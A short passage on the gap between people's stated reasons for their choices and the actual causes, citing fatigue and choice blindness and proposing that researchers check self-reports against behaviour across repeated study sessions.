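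People may also know which features they use without knowing why they stopped using the others. The kidney participant might sincerely say that six features no longer seemed important, when the real reason was that checking them had become tiring. People can plausibly explain even a choice they did not make, as some did in the choice-blindness experiment.

Stated reasons are therefore useful evidence, but they need checking against behaviour. In the five-session study, participants gave their reasons only after the last session, when they had to look back over more than a week. Asking after every session would show whether the participant stopped mentioning the six features at about the time their choices stopped depending on them. Researchers could then retest the person when they are rested to see whether the stated reason still predicts their choices.
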